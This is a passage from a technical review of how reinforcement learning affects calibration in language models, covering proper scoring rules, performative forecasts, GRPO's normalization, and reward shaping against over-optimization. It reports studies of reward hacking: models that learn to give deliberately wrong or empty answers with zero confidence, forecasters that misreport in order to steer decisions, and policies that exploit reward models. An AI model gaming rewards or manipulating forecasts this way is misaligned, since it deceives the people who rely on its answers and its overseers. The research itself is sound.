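Reinforcement learning changes what these probabilities mean. Suppose a model assigns 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, and these are the true chances that each is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, where p is now the probability of writing A. This is the improper rule again, with its maximum at p = 1. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 would move the optimum to 92%. Both values are sensible because A is the better answer, but neither is an estimate of the chance that A is correct.

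Researchers noticed the effect as early as 2023, when OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared calibration before and after post-training. Later papers often cite the report. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that rewording a question affected the chat model's answers more than the pretrained model's.

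Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration more broadly and found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than a third that had also gone through DPO. This comparison helps separate the effect of the objective from that of chat-style training data, though it covers only one model family and DPO is not reinforcement learning.

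Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, shows that using a proper score as the reward does not restore the forecast if the score applies to the probability with which the model sampled its answer. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 minus the Brier loss, the rewards are as follows.

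| Answer sampled | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | −0.036 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | +0.034 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | +0.114 |

The update makes the correct answer less likely and favours the least likely wrong answer most. With only two options, both always get the same reward, so the model learns nothing. This happens because the update treats the reward as a fixed number, although it depends on the policy's own probabilities. k3 was a bad KL penalty for the same reason when it was subtracted from the reward. When Yuan used the same score as an ordinary loss and differentiated through the probability, right answers became more likely and wrong ones less likely.

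The problem disappears if the model states its confidence as a separate number, because the score then applies to that number rather than to the probability that the model would write it. Even then, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can shift the target. All the reports in a group face the same outcome, so the divisor depends on which outcome happened. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, training moves reports towards probabilities proportional to q/σ, where q is the probability of an outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the scores when it happens. If an event has an 80% chance of happening and σ is twice as large when it doesn't happen, the target becomes 89%. Subtracting the group's average score does not shift the target.

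### When the forecast changes the outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper treated q as a constant. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Most later work on scoring rules relies on the assumption without stating it. But q can depend on the forecast, since a forecast of a bank run can cause withdrawals and a forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers elsewhere.

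Suppose that reporting p makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate report is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Such a report is called a fixed point. The expected Brier loss, however, is

(0.3 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.7 − 0.5p)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

This falls all the way to p = 1, where the true chance is 0.8.

| Report | True chance | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
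|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Raising the report above 0.6 makes it less accurate but makes the event easier to predict, and the second effect is larger. The best report under the log score is less exaggerated, at about 0.82, because reporting certainty would give an infinite expected loss. The true chance at that report is 0.71.

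This example is a case of a model in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), where the true chance moves part of the way towards the report. Chan proves that, unless the original chance is exactly 0.5, no strictly proper rule makes reporting that chance optimal.

### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the general case, where a report p makes the true chance f(p). Let G(p) be the expected score, with higher now better, of an accurate report p, and let g be the slope of G. Every proper rule then gives the report an expected score of

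G(p) + g(p) · (f(p) − p),

and the slope of this expression is

g′(p) · (f(p) − p) + g(p) · f′(p).

The first term pulls the report towards accuracy, and the second comes from the report's influence on the outcome. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so an accurate report can be optimal only if g(p) or f′(p) is also zero. For the Brier score, this requires the report to be exactly 0.5 or to have no marginal influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost surely inaccurate.

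Setting the slope to zero also gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − 0.5, so if the influence f′ never exceeds L in size, the error is at most L/2. If the fixed point stays at 0.6 but each one-point change in the report moves the true chance by 0.1 points instead of 0.5, the best report is 0.6125 and the error is about 0.01. With an influence of 0.25, the best report is 0.65 and the error is about 0.04. For the log score, the right-hand side is f′(p) · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p)), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* says that the log score also limits the error in log odds, so it gives some protection against calling an uncertain event nearly certain.

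With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K and the error is at most L/K. For an influence of 0.5, setting K = 50 keeps the error to at most 0.01. But the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so a model trained on this rule would learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given influence.

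They also simulated 948 random linear influences on five outcomes, scored with the Brier rule. The Euclidean distance between the best report and the true distribution averaged 0.10. The influence was often strong in these simulations, so this average illustrates how far the incentive can move a report and is not an estimate for typical forecasts.

### Stopping the gradient

One repair is to remove the influence term from the update. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson consider a forecaster that improves its report while treating the current true chance as a constant. This leaves only g′(p) · (f(p) − p), which for the usual scores is zero only when the report is accurate. In the example, a forecaster that keeps reporting the chance its last report produced would go from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and eventually settle at 0.6.

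Ordinary supervised training already works this way, because the outcome enters the loss as recorded data and no gradient passes through it. Policy gradients instead make a sampled report more likely if it scored well, whatever the reason, so in the example they would push the report towards 1. A search over training settings that selects for the lowest total loss has the same effect. Ye and colleagues avoid the issue during training by using events that had already been resolved, which no forecast can affect. But a model trained on past events could still learn to pursue a good score in general, and use its influence over events once it has some.

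Stopping the gradient also doesn't select a good fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose chance of a run depends on the published forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. A forecaster that keeps reporting the latest true chance would end at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. The Brier score rates these two forecasts equally.

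### Conditional forecasts

Boeken and colleagues instead consider forecasts that are conditional on another variable. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and many follow. No single forecast can be right, but the forecaster can correctly report that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. Distancing separates the forecast from the outcome, because the forecast affects cases only through the government's decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditioning variable separates the forecast from the outcome.

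A correct forecast may not give the forecaster the lowest expected loss. Suppose a decision-maker chooses the action with the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision-maker takes the second and the expected loss falls to 0.19. Because the decision-maker doesn't take the first action, there is no outcome to check the false forecast against.

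Boeken and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. Under some scoring rules, including the log and Brier scores, a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy event can score better than an accurate forecast of a hard one. If the forecast may affect the decision at all, no such rule can guarantee that the best-scoring report is accurate, even for the action taken.

They offer two solutions. The first applies when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best given the forecast. The forecaster's score is then the decision-maker's benefit from the result, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse action worthwhile. This requires a known measure of benefit and a known minimum gap between the actions.

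The second way out is to remove unpredictability from the score and penalise only (p − q)². In the example with 0.3 + 0.5p, that penalty is 0.04 at a report of 1 and zero at 0.6. The true chance q is unknown, but if n independent outcomes follow the same forecast and the event happens in a share s of them, then

(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

equals the penalty on average. It works with as few as two outcomes for each action taken. Many of the forecasts that people worry about influencing, such as a particular bank run, have only one.

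### Competing forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) keeps conditional forecasts but scores several forecasters against each other. Each forecaster receives its own proper score minus the average of the others' scores. Making the outcome more predictable raises every accurate forecaster's proper score equally, so the gain cancels. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast for that action.

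In the example with chances of 50% and 25%, suppose one forecaster again reports 20% for the first action while a rival reports 50%. The decision-maker takes the first action. The dishonest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.34 and the rival's is 0.25, so lying worsens its score by 0.09. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are accurate. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those with this zero-sum form can achieve this.

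The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true chances. A rival that knew nothing and reported 50% for everything would have a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happened. Subtracting that constant would not change the first forecaster's incentive to steer towards predictable actions.

Hudson also trained small networks in a toy setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, letting the gradient pass through each forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the networks' forecasts across all actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the decision-maker's benefit levelled off. With competition, both kept improving, even when random changes to the network made the competing forecasts differ. However, the competing forecasts came from two versions of one network, so their errors were probably much more alike than those of forecasters with separate information.

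## Experiments: models trained to state probabilities

A proper score gives a model the highest expected reward when the number it states is its honest probability. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested whether common reinforcement learning algorithms lead a model to state that number. PPO did, but standard GRPO produced extreme overconfidence because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

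### Two tasks with uncertain outcomes

Both tasks asked for the probability of a yes-or-no event, and the reward was the log score.

For the first task, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A table stood in for the language model. For each category, it held an adjustable preference for each of the 99 probabilities it could report, from 1% to 99%.

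The second task used data from a screen in which biologists had suppressed about 2,000 genes one at a time. Qwen3-4B, an open language model, was trained to read the name of a gene and a list of 15 marker genes, then state the probability that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect the cell characteristic that the markers describe. The test questions covered suppressed genes that were absent from training.

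Calibration error here is the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, averaged over ten bins of forecasts. RLOO, in the table, is an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
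| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with standard GRPO learned to output 99% for every category with a rate above 50% and 1% for every category with a rate below 50%. The calibration error is as expected, since rates above 50% average about 75%, 24 points below 99%.

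Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a report falls, so moving a report from 60% to 99% doesn't change accuracy. A developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the fault. On the gene task, however, GRPO's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, which was a warning sign. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the predictions would settle, so stopping earlier would probably have produced less extreme predictions.

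Clipping made almost no difference. With one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, standard GRPO had a calibration error of 0.239. With ten updates per batch, the error was the same whether the clipping threshold was 0.2 or 0.001. Without the division, the error stayed between 0.002 and 0.005.

The true rates in the synthetic task are known, so each report can be checked against the right answer. The table can also represent any set of reports, so the errors can't come from a network's limited capacity. This is good evidence that the update rule caused them. But the table learns each category separately, from about 500 outcomes, while a language model often sees only one outcome per question and has to learn which questions are alike.

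The gene task includes this difficulty, but nobody knows the true chances, so the model's reports can't be compared with them. Average calibration is a weaker check. Half of the examples in the dataset were strong effects, so a model that always reported 50% would have a calibration error near zero. Strong effects are also much rarer in the original screen. If only 5% of suppressed genes had one, a report of 50% from a model calibrated on the balanced data would correspond to a real chance of 5%.

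### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and a group contains two reports, 70% and 90%. The expected log score of the 90% report is lower by 0.15, so training should favour the 70% report. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference. The better report gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their scores are, which removes the log score's heavy penalty for a confident mistake. The 90% report scores better whenever the event happens, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

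In larger groups, the size of the distortion depends on how spread out the reports are. Let q be the true chance. Let S₁(p) and S₀(p) be the scores of a report p when the event happens and when it doesn't, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ over the policy's reports. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of p is approximately

q · (S₁(p) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q) · (S₀(p) − μ₀)/σ₀.

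Without σ₁ and σ₀, this is the true advantage. With them, the two outcomes get different weights, and the report with the highest advantage has odds of

q/(1 − q) · σ₀/σ₁.

If the reports are spread evenly over the whole scale, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal by symmetry and the division does no harm. Now suppose training has concentrated the reports around some value m. If the true chance were m, an honest report of m would be the best one, so a small change in it could not raise the expected score:

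m · S₁′(m) + (1 − m) · S₀′(m) = 0.

Near m, S₀ therefore changes m/(1 − m) times as fast as S₁, so σ₀/σ₁ is about m/(1 − m). The odds of the new target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. For a true chance of 70%, the new target's odds are 7/3 times the odds of the current reports.

| Reports concentrated around | Target of the next updates |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
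| 84% | 93% |
| 93% | 97% |

As the reports move toward the target, the target moves further away. It stays above the reports if the true chance is above 50% and below them if the true chance is below 50%, so the reports stop only at the end of the scale, as they did in the synthetic task. Bereket and Leskovec found this feedback in simulations with the log score and saw the same pattern of advantages with the Brier score. The argument from slopes applies to any smooth proper score, provided the reports are tightly concentrated.

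The division is much less harmful when each question has one fixed right answer, as in mathematics. All the answers in a group then share one divisor, which changes how much the question counts in training but not which answer training favours. The division causes problems when the same question can turn out either way, or when the model can't distinguish questions with different outcomes.

The effect can also arise without a scoring rule, if an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* studied a case where the reward included a bonus for diversity, and calculated that the division would shift the final probabilities by up to 0.19. After training, the probabilities from 9-billion-parameter models were within 0.01 of the calculated values.

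### Forecasting news events

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to events with several possible outcomes, which gives the q/σ target described earlier. They prove that dividing by σ sharpens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, it may flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

The result applies only to the local update, with fixed evidence and a large group of forecasts, and it leaves out penalties for badly formatted answers. The target also changes whenever the policy does, so the formula does not determine where a whole training run will end. In AlphaBet, the paper's system, the forecasts in a group may rest on different evidence, because each run searches for news separately.

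Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. During training, it searched a dated news archive and forecast 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, usually at several dates before each event closed. The main runs used the Brier score and omitted the division. With several outcomes, the Brier loss adds up the squared errors and can reach 2. On 230 later events, this loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training, scored 0.624 with the same tools.

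Better searching accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. Replacing the untrained model's articles with AlphaBet's lowered a reader's loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

Ye and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed only in the division.

| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Invalid forecasts out of 3,188 |
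|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 13 |

Invalid forecasts received the worst possible loss, 2. Excluding them shrinks the gap between the two models trained on the Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.04. The two models trained on the log score produced few invalid forecasts, so their gap of 0.09 is almost entirely due to the probabilities. The model trained on the log score with the division did slightly worse than a uniform guess. As in the gene task, accuracy did not differ significantly within either pair, and the division made the forecasts too sharp.

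Ye and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) likewise omits the division and the penalty. It omits the penalty because training would otherwise have to balance forecast quality against closeness to the reference model.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

A model can also state its confidence in its own answer, but it can then improve its calibration by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

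*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) prevented this by training only the confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct first answered a trivia question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. With the answer held fixed, PPO trained the stated confidence, using a clipped log score as the reward. Before training, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.35. Training substantially improved its calibration, including on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

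Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be correct. Other combinations lack this property.

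| Chance of being correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least a 65% chance of being correct. With twice the Brier loss, the threshold is 50%. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. The log score is unbounded, so no finite reward is enough.

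The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, trained on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions. The training also omitted GRPO's division. The last column gives the average calibration error over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error elsewhere |
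|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness never had to state a confidence during training, so its poor calibration is unsurprising. The separate classifier is a fairer comparison, and the model trained on the combined reward did only slightly better than the classifier. The prompt explains little of the improvement. When the correctness-only model was asked to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

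An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### When wrong answers pay

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the Brier score alone and let training change its answers. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero, so this time the fault was visible in the accuracy but not in the calibration error.

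The log score produced the same collapse in a small guessing game, where the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. The prompt allowed the model to decline by answering −1 with a confidence of 0, and it declined almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, the model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

On HotpotQA, however, training with the log score did not cause a collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%. Damani and colleagues concluded that the exploit may not appear on many datasets. But their test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when it lacked information.

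Tan, Lin and colleagues did find such selective failures (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
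| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss cut accuracy by a relative 16% on easy questions and 53% on hard ones. Some of the failed answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Declining a question can be sensible when the chance of being right is low, but the 65% threshold here comes from the shape of the log score, not from a judgment about how bad a wrong answer would be.

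The incentive doesn't always have this effect. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. On another mathematics set, BigMath, doubling the Brier loss barely changed accuracy, even on problems the model solved only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns the exploit. They found no sign of the exploit when they gave the log score a weight of about 0.19. At that weight, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only if the attempt has less than about a 1.3% chance of being correct.

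A calibrated confidence may still misrepresent how sure the model is of its answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the model when its stated confidence matches how much its sampled responses agree, with smaller rewards for accuracy and ordinary calibration. But agreement between samples is an imperfect standard, because training on correctness alone pushes a model towards always giving its preferred answer.

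## Experiments: bounding and reshaping a learned reward

A reward model also predicts the probability that one response beats another, which is the sigmoid of the gap between their scores. Developers usually train the policy on the score itself, which has no upper limit. Training on the predicted probability instead would cap the reward at 1, and some researchers have tested whether this prevents over-optimization.

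### Proxy and gold scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the standard way to study over-optimisation. OpenAI's researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

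While the proxy score kept rising, the gold score's rise and fall followed simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for PPO,

where α and β depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the whole gain has disappeared at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at 7.4 times for PPO. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up for longer. A KL penalty only made training settle earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

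*PIRA* (2025) reports the same rise and fall with PPO on the newer Qwen2.5 models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much the peak rises with more preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. For their smallest proxy, log M, which also grows slowly, fitted almost equally well. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the exact relationship may differ under reinforcement learning.

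### Rewarding the predicted preference

More data is therefore an expensive way to delay over-optimization. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed the reward and left the reward model alone. In their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), the reference model also answers each prompt. If r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref the score of the reference answer, the reward is

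σ(r − r_ref).

PAR's reward is the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat a reference answer. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference answers, but using just one worked about as well.

PAR never changes which of two answers to a prompt gets the higher reward, so best-of-n sampling would pick the same answer with or without it. But it does change how much each improvement adds to the average reward that reinforcement learning maximises. Increasing the gap by 1 always adds 1 to the raw score, but it adds 0.23 to PAR's reward when the gap goes from 0 to 1 and 0.004 when it goes from 5 to 6.

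The upper limit also rules out the exploit that Kwa and colleagues described, in which a policy gives a tiny probability to answers with enormous rewards. If no reward exceeds 1, answers that the policy produces 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average reward.

However, PAR does not make the optimal policy safe when the KL penalty is weak. PAR gives an answer with a gap of 8 a reward of 0.9997 and one with a gap of 3 a reward of 0.953. With the penalty coefficient of 0.005 used in the main experiments, the optimal policy would still multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by about 12,000. PAR must therefore protect largely by slowing the policy's progress towards that optimum.

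### Results on Gemma2-2B

Fu and colleagues started with Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and UltraFeedback-Binarized, a dataset of prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer. Filtering left about 33,000 training examples. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and built a reward model from the same base. The reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained the policy with PPO for one pass over the prompts. At ten points during this training, DeepSeek-V3 judged the policy's answers against the starting model's on up to 256 test prompts.

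Training with the raw score as the reward raised the proxy score but made the answers much worse. A user who asked for an introductory slide on chip design in aerospace got a reply that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". Another asked how the price of a trip to the Caribbean compares with that of a trip to Las Vegas, and got a long description of Caribbean resorts with no comparison.

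The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after one pass. The win rates include a correction for answer length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to the running mean plus or minus one standard deviation | 0% |
| Score scaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
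| PAR | 70.8% |

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each of the two higher figures has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. PAR's lead over min-max scaling is therefore modest, but the gap between these two and the failed methods is very large. WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models, also prevented the failure during the first pass. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rates of WARM and min-max scaling fell, while PAR's stayed high.

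### Where the predictions stop matching

PAR's reward is a predicted win rate, so it can be checked against actual wins. Fu and colleagues compared the reward model's predictions with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts for all the reward-shaping methods. Predictions and win rates rose together until the prediction reached about 0.8. Beyond that, a higher prediction did not reliably correspond to a higher win rate.

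This measured limit of the valid range falls at a small score gap. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of only 1.4, but the raw score still rewards the policy for gaps of 3, 5 or 8.

The reward model's accuracy may explain this. A calibrated model that picks the preferred answer 70% of the time is 70% confident on average, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85. A policy with an average prediction above 0.8 already wins by more than the typical gap between answers in the dataset.

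Errors by the judge could explain part of the mismatch. If DeepSeek-V3 chose the wrong answer 10% of the time, a true win rate of 95% would be measured as 86%. But random errors of this kind can't make the measured win rate fall while the true one rises, and with the raw reward the measured rate fell almost to zero on AlpacaEval.

PAR weakens the incentive to go past 0.8 but does not remove it. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to the reward, and moving from 0.8 towards 1 adds up to another 0.2, so two fifths of the reward a policy can gain is in the region where the predictions are unreliable. The incentive weakens because the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 at a prediction of 0.5 to 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.95. The figure of 0.8 comes from one dataset and one judge, and a more accurate reward model might stay calibrated at higher predictions.

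### Why a bound is not enough

Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running mean failed completely, even though it limits the reward at any given moment. This is probably because the limits move with the policy's own scores. If scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the upper limit is 3. Once training raises the average to 5, with the same standard deviation, the upper limit is 6, and an answer that scores 6 is no longer clipped.

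Fu and colleagues tried a fixed ceiling, replacing every score above a set value, such as 5, with that value. Lower ceilings led to less reward hacking. In their main comparison, the runs that used raw, standardised or clipped scores began to fail when the average score reached about 6. Under PAR and min-max scaling, the average never got that high.

A single ceiling affects each prompt differently because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Suppose the reference answers score 5 on one prompt and −4 on another. With a ceiling of 5, the policy gets no extra reward for beating the reference on the first prompt, but on the second it is rewarded for beating it by up to 9 points. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that training towards one global maximum pushes some prompts into shortcuts, because the highest reward a good answer can reach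 varies by prompt.

Applying a sigmoid without subtracting the reference score has the same problem. For the prompts above, σ(r) has a slope of 0.007 at a score of 5 and 0.018 at −4, so the policy would learn slowly on both. Subtracting the reference score gives both a slope of 0.25 at the start. In the experiments, the sigmoid without this subtraction did much worse than PAR with a single reference answer. Subtracting the reference score also improved the results for tanh, a similar S-shaped function.

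If the reward model ranks ordinary answers wrongly, limiting the reward does not help, and neither does limiting the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this for limits on the search, using an exact model with five possible outputs. When the proxy was wrong about outputs close to the starting distribution, even a tightly limited search lowered the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.04, while the proxy reward reached 0.87.

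### The log-sigmoid transformation

A year before PAR, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had derived a similar reward from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The aim is a policy that writes answers as the starting model would, but weighted by the probability that each one is good. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), so with β = 1 the reward that achieves this aim is the logarithm of that probability:

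log σ(r − r_ref).

They illustrate the effect with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. The log-sigmoid reward raises it by only 1%, which seems right because a reader would find the two answers hard to tell apart.

Above the reference score, PAR and the log-sigmoid are nearly the same. Below it they differ greatly, as their slopes show.

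| Score gap over the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The log-sigmoid concentrates training on the worst answers, while PAR gives bad and terrible answers nearly the same reward. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, so an answer with a gap of −8 gets a reward of about −8.

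The logarithm is useful when developers combine several rewards. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. The two answers' raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.45 and favours the balanced answer. If the judgments on the two qualities are independent for a given answer, each product is the probability that the answer is good on both.

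Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a small PaLM 2 model, with separate runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. At every KL divergence the runs reached, the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw score. It therefore did more than stop training early, which was all the KL penalty achieved in the gold-model experiments. The policy also wrote fewer lists and told users to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, because subtracting a constant for each prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw score.

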